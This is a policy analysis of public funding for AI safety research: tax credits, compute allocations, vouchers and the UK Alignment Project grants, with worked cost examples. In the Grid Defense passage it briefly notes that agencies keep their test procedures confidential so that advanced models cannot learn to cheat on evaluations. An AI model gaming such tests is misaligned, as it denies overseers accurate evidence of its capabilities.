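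Much of the framework would also be irrelevant to a developer that never trains a powerful model. A company that makes testing tools, for example, has no powerful model of its own to monitor for dangerous capabilities. A short standard form for developers below a set size would remove most of the cost.

The duty to publish could hurt the start-up more than the nonprofit laboratory. The laboratory usually wants other people to read and use its results. The start-up may be selling the method it would have to disclose, and a larger competitor could then copy it. ARI's memo allows redactions for security but does not mention trade secrets.

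### The orphan drug analogy

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. The laboratories collect the rewards of powerful AI, while the public bears much of the risk of a disaster. The article proposes a tax credit for safety research and a tax incentive for customers who buy secure AI products. Under the proposal, the government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

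The research credit is modeled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave pharmaceutical companies a tax credit for work on diseases too rare to be profitable. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, writes that hundreds of drugs for such diseases won approval in the following decades. He argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, so the credit solved a problem of allocation rather than financing by changing where they spent their next dollar. He sees the same problem in AI, and points out that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured but gave the team only 1% to 2%.

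Suppose a safety project would cost a laboratory $1 million and bring it $800,000 in benefits, perhaps by preventing failures that drive customers away. The laboratory would lose $200,000, so it would not fund the project. A 25% tax credit would reduce the cost to $750,000, and the laboratory would gain $50,000. If the project were worth only $400,000 to the laboratory, it would still lose $350,000 with the credit and would not fund the project, however large the benefit to the public. A laboratory may also reject a profitable safety project if it could earn more by using the same researchers and machines to build a stronger model.

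*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives some theoretical support for concentrating on model providers. It models one provider and several competing companies that build products on its AI. The provider may invest too little in safety because its fees do not capture the full benefit. Competition generally pushes the other companies, which include small developers building on someone else's model, to invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, though this could still be less than the public would want. Tsoy's model covers common errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main reason Eyal-Cohen and Arbel want a subsidy.

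A nonprofit safety laboratory has the reverse of the drug companies' problem. It already spends its whole budget on safety, so there is nothing to reallocate, and what it lacks is money. Suppose it raises $1 million a year in donations, receives a refund of 25% on all its research and spends every refund on more research. Its yearly spending, S, would settle at the point where donations and refunds together cover it:

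S = $1,000,000 + 0.25 × S, so S ≈ $1,333,000

The refund would pay for a third more safety work if donors did not give less in response. But under ARI's baseline, a laboratory with steady spending would receive nothing. The baseline makes sense for a rich company that might collect a subsidy for work it had already planned, but it removes most of the benefit for an organisation that would spend the subsidy on safety anyway.

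The start-up falls between these cases. A credit might persuade it to spend more of its time on safety work, but only if the cash arrived while the company still needed it. The orphan drug credit is a poor model because it is non-refundable. It was also not the only incentive for companies to develop new drugs, since the 1983 law gives the maker of an approved orphan drug seven years of exclusive marketing rights. A developer gets no comparable reward for a safety technique, and no regulator certifies that the technique works.

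### Customers, penalties and public research

The customer credit would help small developers even less. In Arbel's example, a business that bought AI services from a certified provider would get a tax credit of perhaps 10% of the price. If the start-up sold $300,000 of services a year, its customers would save $30,000. If certification cost the start-up $50,000 a year, that would be more than its customers saved. The cost would recur because Arbel suggests updating the certification standards once or twice a year. A provider with $1 billion of sales could offer customers $100 million in savings with the same certificate. A nonprofit that publishes research and sells nothing would gain no customers from the credit.

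The plan to fund public research is more promising for nonprofits. In the 2025 working paper behind the article, which University of Akron tax scholar Narotzki reviewed, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel proposed tax surcharges on companies that fail to meet safety standards, with the revenue going to independent safety research and benchmarks. An independent laboratory could receive this money whether or not it owed tax. But if the surcharges led more companies to meet the standards, there would be less money for research.

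The working paper also recommended direct research subsidies and faster write-offs for safety investments, according to Narotzki. Of the two, only the subsidies would bring cash to an unprofitable developer.

### Who would collect a refundable credit?

A refundable credit would help developers that owe no tax, but most of the money would go to large developers. At a rate of 25%, a loss-making laboratory that spent $1 billion on safety would receive $250 million, while a start-up that spent $200,000 would receive $50,000. If the programme paid two such laboratories and 500 such start-ups, the laboratories would receive $500 million of the $525 million, or 95%.

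Much of that money might pay for safety work the laboratories would have done anyway. If each laboratory would have spent $950 million without the credit, the government would be paying it $250 million for $50 million of new research.

Congress could cap the spending that earns the credit, pay a higher rate on the first part of it, or do both. The table compares some possible designs, assuming that all the spending qualifies, there is no baseline, and nonprofits can receive direct pay.

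| Design | Start-up spending $200,000 | Nonprofit spending $1 million | Loss-making laboratory spending $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% with no cap | $50,000 | $250,000 | $250 million |
| 25% on the first $4 million | $50,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| 50% on the first $500,000, then 25% up to $4 million | $100,000 | $375,000 | $1.125 million |
| The same rates, with refunds only for small developers | $100,000 | $375,000 | No cash; a $1.125 million credit to carry forward |

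Doubling the rate for small claims would cost little. Five hundred start-ups would together collect $50 million at the 50% rate, a fifth of what one large laboratory would receive from the uncapped credit. The higher rate would help to cover fixed costs such as the framework, but it would also make false or inflated claims more tempting.

A cap removes the incentive Arbel wants to create, because a laboratory that has already spent $4 million receives nothing for further safety work. No single credit can both reward additional spending at large laboratories and keep most of the money for small developers. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue more generally in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that governments must match each AI tax measure to a specific harm and objective. This suggests separate rules for the two groups. Small developers could receive a capped refund on all their safety spending, and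 large laboratories could receive an uncapped credit on spending above a fixed baseline. In the example, that credit would pay $12.5 million on the extra $50 million of work, a twentieth of the cost of the uncapped refund.

Under a size test based on revenue, a new laboratory that had raised $2 billion but sold nothing would count as small, so total spending or assets would be a better measure. The rules would also need to treat companies under common control as one company, as the payroll offset does.

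A sharp cut-off at $10 million of total annual spending would also penalise growth, because a company just below it could lose its whole $1 million refund by hiring one more person. The maximum refund could instead fall evenly from $1 million at $10 million of total spending to zero at $50 million. Each extra $1 million of spending would then reduce the company's refund by $25,000.

A cap per employee would not have the same effect, because the limit rises with the size of the company. BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) describes a bill for a 30% credit on AI training costs, limited to $2,500 per employee a year. A company with ten employees could claim up to $25,000 a year, while one with 50,000 employees could claim up to $125 million.

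### What Congress did

Congress passed the reconciliation law in July 2025 without ARI's credit. The law restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs, as Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* notes. The deduction applies equally to safety work and to work on more powerful models.

Arbel argued in April 2026 that tax credits suit the present political mood because they impose no restrictions on American companies, but no AI safety credit has passed yet. As of August 3, 2026, the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

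Later tax bills on AI have mostly concerned jobs. The AI Workforce Training Act has been in committee since its introduction in February 2026.

A broader AI bill from the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) includes a tax credit related to employee cybersecurity education. In August 2026, three House Democrats instead proposed a tax on AI developers that would fund a new oversight office meant to prevent mass unemployment (Nextgov, *Tech Bills of the Week*, 2026).

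## How do governments pay for compute directly, and who gains?

Tax credits do little for a developer whose main cost is compute, because the wages it pays limit the American payroll offset, and refunds in other countries arrive long after the compute bill is due. Some governments therefore subsidise compute directly. They may give developers free time on public supercomputers, known as a compute allocation. They may also arrange lower prices at approved cloud companies, often with a compute voucher that pays part of the bill. Others, such as Canada, repay part of a bill the developer has already paid.

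None of these subsidies requires the recipient to have a taxable profit or a payroll. How much a developer gains depends on how much cash it must put up first, and on whether the company selling the compute can keep the subsidy by raising its price.

### Free time on public machines

To apply for an allocation, a developer writes a proposal that describes the project and the software and estimates how many processor-hours the work will need. A processor-hour is one graphics processor (GPU) running for an hour. The operator checks that the applicant is eligible and that its code will run on the machine. For large requests, reviewers also judge the merit of the work. A successful applicant receives an account, moves its code and data to the machine, and joins a queue with the other users. Unused hours usually lapse at the end of the period, and the developer then files a final report on how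 it used the time.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a pilot that the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits. These partners contribute machine time, cloud credits, data and software, and hundreds of research projects have used the resource. Researchers at US universities and nonprofits can apply, but start-ups can apply only if they already hold a federal research grant, so a nonprofit safety laboratory is more likely to qualify than most start-ups. NSF says its newer AI programmes build on the pilot, but they mostly fund automated laboratories and scientific datasets, which are of little use to a developer that needs processors.

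Britain's AI Research Resource is built around Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia processors, and a smaller one in Cambridge called Dawn. Researchers and small companies in the UK can use it for free for approved projects. The government has said it will expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

The European Union's AI Factories combine a public supercomputer with staff who train and advise its users. By October 2025 the EU had selected 19 of them. Under the 2025 access rules, a start-up or small company pays nothing for approved innovation projects. It can request up to 50,000 processor-hours through Fast Lane, where the target is to give access within four working days and the access lasts up to three months. Larger requests go through a separate competition with fixed dates.

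The factory in Barcelona is one of the furthest along. Rojas (2026), in *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups*, reports that the factory's accelerator programme for start-ups moved from a pilot into full operation in October 2026, and that the factory has delivered more than 800 services since April 2025. That count includes mentoring and training, so it overstates the number of developers using the machine. But some companies do train products there, including Qatium, which makes software for water utilities. It trained its own models on the Barcelona supercomputer, and more than 250 utilities in 16 countries use its platform.

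A limit on processor-hours also works as a rough size test, without any rule about revenue. Fifty thousand hours is enough to run about 23 processors for three months, which is a serious experiment for a small developer. It would make little difference to a large laboratory that trains frontier models, even one making a loss.

### Discounts and vouchers

With a discount, the developer uses a commercial provider and the government pays part of the price. The government first approves a list of providers, usually after asking them to bid. The developer applies with a description of its project, and an official or committee approves a quantity of compute. The developer picks a provider from the list and pays its own share as it uses the processors. The provider bills the government for the rest, and the developer reports on its use and results at the end.

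India has the largest programme of this kind outside China. The IndiaAI Mission pays up to 40% of the price of compute for eligible users, including start-ups, universities, researchers and students. According to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, the mission had brought more than 45,000 processors into the scheme by June 2026 and plans to spend ₹4,563 crore (roughly $500 million) on compute. That is 44% of the mission's total budget.

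Take-up has been modest for a programme of that size. Financial Express reports an official count of 237 projects that had used the subsidised compute by August 2026, or one for every 190 processors. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that uptake has not been enough and that the 14 companies that won bids to supply the processors are likely to sell capacity to foreign customers.

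Indian universities complain that they cannot get enough compute. In Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch as AI research drives demand*, Ram Kumar Kakani, the vice-chancellor of RV University in Bengaluru, says academia has received a very small share of the subsidised compute. His university is considering sharing machines with its neighbours, and Cochin University of Science and Technology already rents time on its 24-processor facility to researchers elsewhere.

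Processors can sit unused while universities remain frustrated, because a 40% discount still leaves 60% of the price to pay. A start-up with investors may have that money, but a university group often has a grant that covers little beyond salaries. Universities also told Mint that they need predictable access for long projects, which a discount alone does not guarantee. Kakani suggests giving every project approved by the national research foundation a set number of processor-hours along with its grant. The people least able to pay would then receive an allocation instead of a discount, without having to apply a second time.

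Chinese cities use vouchers to subsidize compute. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing has committed 100 million yuan a year, about $14 million, to computing subsidies for companies that offer services based on large AI models, and that Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar schemes. Shenzhen's plan of late 2024 is more generous, with up to 500 million yuan of vouchers a year. These cover up to half of a company's contract for training compute, or 60% for a start-up, with a ceiling of 10 million yuan per company.

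A voucher helps the customer's cash flow most if the provider redeems it. If the customer has to pay the whole invoice and submit the voucher afterwards, it works as a reimbursement.

### Repaying part of a cloud bill

Canada opened its AI Compute Access Fund in June 2025 with up to C$300 million. It is open to Canadian companies with fewer than 500 employees, so it excludes nonprofit laboratories, university groups and large developers, even unprofitable ones. The fund repays up to two-thirds of the cost of compute from Canadian cloud services and up to half the cost from foreign ones. Each project can receive between C$100,000 and C$5 million.

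The company applies with a technical plan, a budget and evidence that it can finance its own share. The first call stayed open for about five weeks, until the end of July 2025, so a company founded that autumn could not apply. A successful applicant signs an agreement with the government, pays the provider for the compute, and submits a claim with its invoices and proof of payment. Officials check the claim before the government reimburses the company. At the end of the project, the company reports on its results, and the government can recover money spent on costs that did not qualify.

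The minimum award of C$100,000 excludes the smallest projects, because at the two-thirds rate a company must spend C$150,000 on compute to receive it. An independent researcher who spends C$20,000 a year on experiments could not use the fund even with a registered company. If every project received the maximum of C$5 million, the fund would pay for only 60 projects.

### An $800,000 bill under each programme

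Suppose the start-up from the earlier examples could move to any country and still faced the same $800,000 compute bill. Leodex's *AMP PBC Raises $1.3B for GPU Utility Grid to Democratize AI Compute* puts the rental price of an Nvidia B200, a high-end AI processor, at $4.89 an hour. This is a single figure from a minor trade site, but it is adequate for an illustration. At that price, $800,000 buys about 164,000 hours, or nearly 19 processors running all year.

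Suppose the start-up wins a full Fast Lane allocation of 50,000 free hours on the supercomputer in Barcelona, which uses an older processor, the H100. If the H100 does half as much work in an hour as the B200, the allocation replaces 25,000 hours of B200 rental, worth about $122,000. The start-up would still have to pay $678,000 for the rest of its computing. Replacing the whole bill would take about 327,000 H100 hours, far more than the Fast Lane limit.

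In India, a 40% discount saves the start-up $320,000. The start-up pays the remaining $480,000 over the year as the provider's invoices arrive, and doesn't have to advance the government's share. A Shenzhen voucher at the 60% rate would save it $480,000 and leave $320,000 to pay.

In Canada, the start-up gets back two-thirds of its bill, or $533,000, if it uses a Canadian cloud service, but it has to pay first. If it spends the same amount every month, claims at the end of each quarter and receives the money two months later, it will have paid $333,000 by the time the first refund arrives at the end of May. The refundable two-thirds of that, $222,000, is in effect a loan to the government. The amount owed to the company then varies between about $89,000 and $222,000. If the company borrows at 15% to cover it, the interest comes to about $23,000 a year, unless its cloud supplier agrees to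 wait for payment.

| | Fast Lane allocation, Barcelona | IndiaAI discount | Canadian fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the start-up | About $122,000 | $320,000 | $533,000 |
| Left for the start-up to pay | $678,000 | $480,000 | $267,000 |
| Most it must advance for the government | Nothing | Nothing | $222,000 |

*The Canadian column assumes a Canadian provider, and all three assume the same market price for compute.*

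Canada's programme is therefore the most generous for start-ups, but they can use it only if they can raise the money. The main obstacle is finding a lender, since financing costs only about 4% of the subsidy. A company with a signed agreement and a record of accepted claims should find one more easily than a company with only an unused tax credit, because the government owes the money whether or not the company makes a profit.

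Money from the fund reduces what the start-up can claim under Canada's 35% research credit, because Canadian rules subtract government assistance from the spending that earns the credit. If all its rented compute qualified, the credit alone would be worth $280,000. If the start-up had received $533,000 from the fund, it could claim the credit only on the remaining $267,000. That would add $93,000 and bring total support to 78% of the bill.

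An allocation is also worth less than its market price because the start-up has to adapt its software to an unfamiliar machine and wait in the queue. If an engineer on $150,000 a year spends six weeks adapting the software, that costs $17,000, or about a seventh of the allocation's value. For a research group that already uses public supercomputers, the cost may be close to zero.

An allocation protects a start-up from rising prices because it provides a fixed number of compute hours. Leodex reports that B200 rental prices have roughly doubled since January 2026. A grant of $100,000 in cloud credits would have bought about 41,000 hours in January and now buys about half as many. With a 40% discount, the government shares the increase, but the start-up still pays about twice as much for the same work.

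Developers may also be unable to buy compute even when they have the money. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, noted in its account of a Politico report that large providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI laboratories. A small developer with a voucher could then find that nobody will rent it a cluster for three weeks. Public machines avoid this problem, and so could a company that reserves capacity in bulk and rents it out in small amounts.

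### National Compute's donation to the Genesis Mission

National Compute is building a network that pools capacity from several cloud providers and rents it to researchers, companies and government agencies, which pay only for what they use. It aims for 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and Antena 3 reports that it has 750 megawatts allocated so far.

In early October 2026, the company planned to give the Trump administration $100 million in compute credits for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. Researchers can spend the credits on computing but cannot turn them into cash. Politico's sources expected the announcement at a White House science event, and the White House declined to comment beforehand.

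At the event on October 8, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. The list does not include National Compute, but it does include a company called AMP, which pledged exactly $100 million.

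AMP's pledge is probably the donation that Politico described. Anjney Midha, a co-founder of National Compute, is also the entrepreneur behind AMP. The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI 'grid'* (2026) describes AMP as a start-up that helps other start-ups, universities and organisations pool their resources to buy computing power. The amounts and business plans match, but the published list does not connect AMP with National Compute.

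It is hard to tell how much computing the pledge will provide. At $4.89 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 20 million B200 hours, enough to run 2,300 processors for a year. At January's prices, it would have paid for twice as many hours. The White House did not say over what period the credits would be delivered, how they would be divided among agencies or how they would be valued, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*.

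Donors value credits at a price they choose, which may be much higher than what the credits cost them. If a processor would otherwise stand idle and costs $1 an hour to run, donating an hour priced at $4.89 costs the donor $1. If a paying customer was waiting, it costs the full $4.89. Donors also gain when researchers build software around their products and later pay to keep using them. The credits are still worth something to recipients, but $2.4 billion of credits should not be counted in a government budget as though it were cash.

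Small developers will find this money hard to get. The Genesis Mission began at the Department of Energy, and the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes its expansion to more than 15 agencies, which will support work on a set list of national science challenges. The challenges are about using AI for science, so research on the safety of AI systems has to fit under one of them. The Department of Energy had already announced more than $800 million of partner support in July, including compute credits. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that the first 278 awards went to teams that included more companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits. Large teams needed a private partner to apply for that funding, so a start-up's best chance is to join a team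 as that partner.

Amazon's cloud business will provide up to $50 million in credits over three years to federal science agencies and their research partners, who must propose projects. MeriTalk reports that the credits apply to existing contracts, which favours current customers and can exclude newcomers.

National Compute's second programme, Grid Defense, is closer to safety work. It lets government agencies use an AI agent to test AI models before deciding whether to use them. Agencies set their own test procedures and keep them confidential, partly to prevent advanced models from learning how to cheat. Each public-sector user receives $100 in credits, which buys about 20 hours on one B200 processor. That is enough to try the service but not to study a large model in depth.

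### How a subsidy changes the price

The $533,000 in the Canadian example holds only if cloud companies charge the same price with the subsidy as without it. The subsidy may let them charge more, in which case part of it goes to them, even though the government pays the start-up. Economists call the final division of the benefit the subsidy's incidence.

The division depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase the amount they offer when the price rises by 1%. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%. In a competitive market where every purchase earns the same small subsidy, the buyers' share is:

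supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If the supply elasticity is 0.5 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers gain 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one-third, of the subsidy. Suppose compute costs $5 an hour and the government pays $1 towards every hour anyone buys. Buyers end up paying about $4.67, and sellers receive about $5.67. At those prices, buyers want 6.7% more compute and sellers offer 6.7% more, so the market balances. If the whole dollar went to buyers, they would want 20% more compute, but sellers would have no reason to supply more, and the shortage would push the price back up.

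These elasticities are illustrative, and the right values depend on the time period, because providers cannot build a data centre in a month. If supply elasticity is only 0.1 at first, buyers keep 9% of a market-wide subsidy and sellers 91%. Over several years, with new factories and power stations, supply elasticity might rise to 4, and buyers would keep 80%. Rental prices have doubled since January, which looks more like the first case, so a general compute subsidy paid now would mostly benefit those who already own processors.

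The result would not change if the government paid the $1 to sellers instead, because competition would bring the buyers' price down to the same $4.67. With the same elasticities, buyers of compute would get about a third of the benefit of the data-centre tax credit OpenAI has requested, through lower prices, and the largest buyers would get most of that third. A credit for new buildings should help buyers somewhat more than the short-run figures suggest, because an owner has to add capacity to earn it.

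### Why a small programme is different

Most public compute programmes cover only a tiny part of the market. Suppose the $1 subsidy applies to 1% of the hours sold, and that subsidised and unsubsidised customers pay the same market price. The programme adds only a little to total demand, so the price rises only a little:

1% × $1 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) ≈ $0.007

For each $1 of government subsidy, a buyer pays the provider about 0.7 cents more, so it keeps over 99% of the subsidy. Canada's C$300 million is spread over several years, while according to The Star, leading AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The Canadian subsidy's effect on the world price of compute is therefore too small to measure.

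Other buyers pay for part of this gain. For each subsidised hour, the market sells 99 others, and each of those costs its buyer 0.7 cents more, or about 66 cents in total. Sellers still gain about two-thirds of what the government spends, as in the market-wide case, but they collect it in tiny amounts from all buyers. Each unsubsidised developer loses a negligible amount. But if many governments ran large programmes at once while supply was tight, developers outside the programmes, such as independent researchers and nonprofits, would pay noticeably more.

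When a government gives developers free time on a public machine, no seller can raise the price of that time. The government's purchase of processors adds to demand like any other purchase, but the developer still gets every hour it was promised.

### How approved providers can take the subsidy back

A small programme loses this advantage if its customers can spend the subsidy at only a few companies, because each company then knows that subsidised customers have few alternatives.

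Suppose compute costs $5 an hour on the open market, and a programme pays 40% of the bill at one approved provider. If the provider charges $5, the customer pays $3. If the provider raises its price to $7, the customer pays $4.20, still less than the open-market price. The customer has no reason to leave until the price reaches $8.33, when its 60% share is $5. At that price, the government pays $3.33 an hour, and the provider keeps all of it. With a two-thirds subsidy, the price could reach $15 before the customer had a reason to leave.

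Competition among the approved companies holds the price down, but the price can rise even if they don't collude. Only two of them may offer the type of processor the customer needs, or only one may have a large cluster free that month. Customers also make less effort to find a lower price when somebody else pays most of the bill. Under a two-thirds subsidy, a developer that finds a price $1 lower saves only 33 cents.

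Canada's two rates create a milder form of the same problem. A developer that uses a foreign provider charging $5 an hour gets half of it back and ends up paying $2.50. If a Canadian provider charged $7.50, the developer would still end up paying $2.50, because the fund covers two-thirds of the price. Canadian providers can therefore charge up to 50% more than foreign ones and still keep the customer. If they charge the full 50% more, the higher rate supports Canada's cloud industry and gives the developer nothing extra. The government may want this, since the fund is part of a strategy to build up domestic computing, but officials should then count the money as industrial policy and not as help for start-ups.

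India fixes prices through bidding. Providers compete to offer the lowest hourly price for each type of processor, and that price becomes the scheme's rate, Business Standard explains. The approved companies then cannot raise their price when a subsidised customer arrives. But if the world price climbs, a provider that could earn twice as much from a foreign customer has little reason to keep its best processors free for Indian researchers, so the programme also needs to reserve a quantity of compute.

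Another safeguard is to pay a fixed sum per hour instead of a percentage of the price. If the government pays $2 an hour whatever the price, the customer pays all of any $1 increase and has a strong reason to switch providers. The provider can capture at most $2 an hour. Governments can also let developers spend the money at any qualified provider, so that the larger market again limits how much a provider can raise its price.

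### When the seller also controls the model

The simple formula assumes that many sellers offer the same product. But many small developers pay a company such as OpenAI for access to its model and for the compute to fine-tune it (adapt it to their own data), rather than renting processors alone. The company selling the compute is then also the only seller of that model, and it can react to a subsidy in ways the formula leaves out.

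Qian and colleagues study a market with one model provider and two competing companies that build products on its model, such as legal assistants. The companies prepare their own data at their own expense. They pay the provider one fee for fine-tuning and another each time they use the fine-tuned model, and the provider covers the cost of computing. More fine-tuning makes a product better. Qian and colleagues then examine whether a compute subsidy leaves consumers better off after all three companies have adjusted their prices and effort.

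A compute subsidy helps consumers only when computing and data preparation costs are fairly low. When those costs are high, increasing price competition between the two companies is more effective. Measures that sharpen competition on quality, such as action against false claims about AI products, help consumers at any level of cost. Under some conditions, a compute subsidy raises the profits of the provider and both companies as well as the gains to consumers.

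Qian and colleagues find that as computing costs fall, a subsidy can go from ineffective to effective. This suggests that governments may be tempted to subsidise compute at the wrong time, since political pressure for help is greatest when compute is expensive. They also find that falling costs can reduce the profits of companies that build on an AI model, even while consumers and the model's provider gain. Cheaper compute for everyone may therefore not make a small developer richer, because its rivals get cheaper compute too.

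The recommendation to wait for lower costs applies only to programmes meant to make products better and cheaper, because success in the model means gains to consumers. A nonprofit that fine-tunes an AI model to study deception sells nothing to consumers and doesn't compete on price, so its work may deserve support most when compute is most expensive.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), presents a second economic model, in which a subsidy can do harm. An established developer sells its AI model to one company, the deployer, which adapts it for its own users. The developer chooses its fee and how open to be, meaning how much information, tooling and freedom it gives the deployer. Openness makes adaptation cheaper, but it also makes a later switch to another AI model easier. In the second of two periods, a rival developer appears and the deployer may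 switch, though its experience with the first AI model makes staying cheaper.

The established developer has three strategies, depending on how valuable that experience is:

- It can charge a high fee with full openness, and accept that the deployer will leave.
- It can charge a high fee but restrict openness, so that leaving is harder.
- It can charge a low fee with fairly generous openness, so that the deployer uses the model a great deal and learns enough to want to stay.

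A subsidy for each use of the model makes high fees more attractive to the developer, because the government pays part of them. If the developer was charging a high fee and restricting openness, a small subsidy can lead it to open up fully, which benefits both developers, the deployer and consumers. But if it was charging a low fee to build loyalty, the subsidy can lead it to stop doing so, raise the fee by more than the subsidy and restrict openness as well.

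Suppose the developer's fee is $1.00 per use and the government starts paying 10 cents of it. If the developer raises its fee to $1.15, the deployer pays $1.05 and is worse off than with no subsidy. The deployer's share of the subsidy is then minus 50%, whereas in the competitive formula the buyer's share cannot fall below zero. The deployer's costs of adapting the model also rise, so it adapts the model less, and Xu and colleagues find that total welfare falls even before subtracting the government's spending on the subsidy.

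Requiring the developer to be fully open does not reliably solve the problem. In the same model, such a rule can make the rival so attractive that the established developer stops trying to keep its customer and immediately raises its fee. The harm can disappear if the deployer can transfer its experience to another AI model. A small developer therefore has a reason to keep its tests and tools usable with several AI models, whether or not it receives a subsidy.

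Both models are theoretical, and neither includes an estimate of how often real providers behave this way. The harmful result in the second occurs only if the subsidy is large enough to change the developer's strategy. Public vouchers for twenty start-ups will not lead OpenAI to change its worldwide prices, but a national programme that paid for millions of uses of one company's model might lead that company to change its own, particularly if it negotiated a separate price for the programme.

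The risk also applies only to subsidies for using a particular company's model. A developer that downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and runs it on rented processors can change cloud providers without changing models. Much safety research needs this kind of access because it examines what happens inside a model as well as its answers. For such developers, governments should pay for processor-hours that can be used with any model. If a programme will also cover the leading closed models, governments should agree on the fees for those models before announcing the subsidy.

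## How do conditional grants for safety research work?

Compute programmes pay for processors, but safety research also needs people. A conditional grant can pay for both if the recipient does the stated work and keeps to the contract. The recipient has to win a competition, and it often needs a legal identity and enough cash to work for several months before the first payment.

The best-documented public example is the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The project funds research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under human control.

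### From the call to the final report

Applications to the Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and closed six weeks later. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants confirm that they belong to a university, a registered nonprofit or a company, and give the organisation's registration number. They then submit an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the timetable and 200 on the budget, and list up to five earlier pieces of research.

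AISI judges this first application on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and an applicant must pass all five. Each shortlisted team then works for about four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helps it write a full proposal and a detailed budget. A separate panel, which doesn't include the sponsor, assesses the result.

An organisation that wins a grant signs a funding agreement and aims to start within two weeks. It reports on agreed milestones, claims its costs every month and submits a final report, which AISI checks against the promised outcomes.

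If the recipient cannot finish, the funders can stop paying and ask for part of the money back unless the recipient has a good reason, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Under the model contract from DSIT, the British science ministry that funds AISI, the recipient must also return any money DSIT paid by mistake immediately, and any unspent advance within 30 days of a request. If it passed money to partners, it is responsible for getting that back too. Government auditors can inspect its use of the grant for seven years after the agreement ends.

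### Who drops out before the money arrives

AISI welcomes independent researchers but pays grants only to organisations. It decides case by case how to handle this, usually by pairing the researcher with a host organisation that receives and manages the grant. Researchers who set up a company instead cannot charge the cost to the project, because AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes registration and legal fees for new entities. PhD students usually cannot lead a project, because the lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host for the whole grant period.

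AISI also rejects applicants that look financially unstable, which could exclude a new nonprofit laboratory funded by one donor. A laboratory that passes this check still needs cash to start work, because DSIT accepts claims only for costs the recipient has already paid.

Public funders can give grants to individuals. ARIA (2024), a British research agency that also backs the Alignment Project, has a standard contract for such grants. Foresight Institute, a private funder, opens its *Secure AI Grant* to individuals and aims to decide within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline.

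Start-ups face different limits. A company that sells goods or services may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in small public subsidies over the past three fiscal years. DSIT also requires that the funded work involve no economic activity, so a start-up could hardly use the grant to develop a testing tool for sale. As an alternative to a grant, AISI introduces companies to private investors in the coalition. This solves the cash problem, but it is ordinary venture capital, so the investors receive shares in return. An investment of $200,000 that values the company at $2 million would give the investor a tenth of the company.

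### What the public programmes have paid for

The Alignment Project started with about £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13. The winners came from eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average award was £450,000.

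AISI's two earlier schemes offered smaller sums. The Systemic Safety Grants support research on protecting hospitals, financial markets, energy grids and other essential systems as they adopt AI. The Challenge Fund covers AI misuse, cyber-attacks and ways of strengthening safeguards. AISI's *Grants* gives the Challenge Fund's award sizes and eligibility rules, and UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* gives its budget. The £4 million figure for the first phase of the Systemic Safety Grants comes from Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, and fits the 20 awards of up to £200,000 that AISI announced.

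| | Alignment Project | Challenge Fund | Systemic Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £27 million | £5 million | £8.5 million, with £4 million in the first phase |
| Size of award | £50,000 to £1 million, with exceptions above that | £50,000 to £200,000 | Up to £200,000 |
| Who may apply | Universities, nonprofits and companies; individuals usually through a host | Universities and nonprofits | Research teams; partnerships with industry and civil society favoured |
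| Projects funded | 60 | Not stated | 20 |
| Compute | Cloud credits | Case by case | Where needed |

Amazon's cloud business offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in computing credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The full amount would buy about 1.3 million processor-hours at $1.30 to the pound and the B200 rental price used earlier. Split equally, that would let each of the 60 projects run two or three processors for a year. This is useful for experiments on existing models, but far too little to train a frontier model.

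Canada's AI safety institute contributed up to $1 million to the same fund through CIFAR. This money was reserved for Canadian research, so Canadian teams applied to the British programme and competed under its rules.

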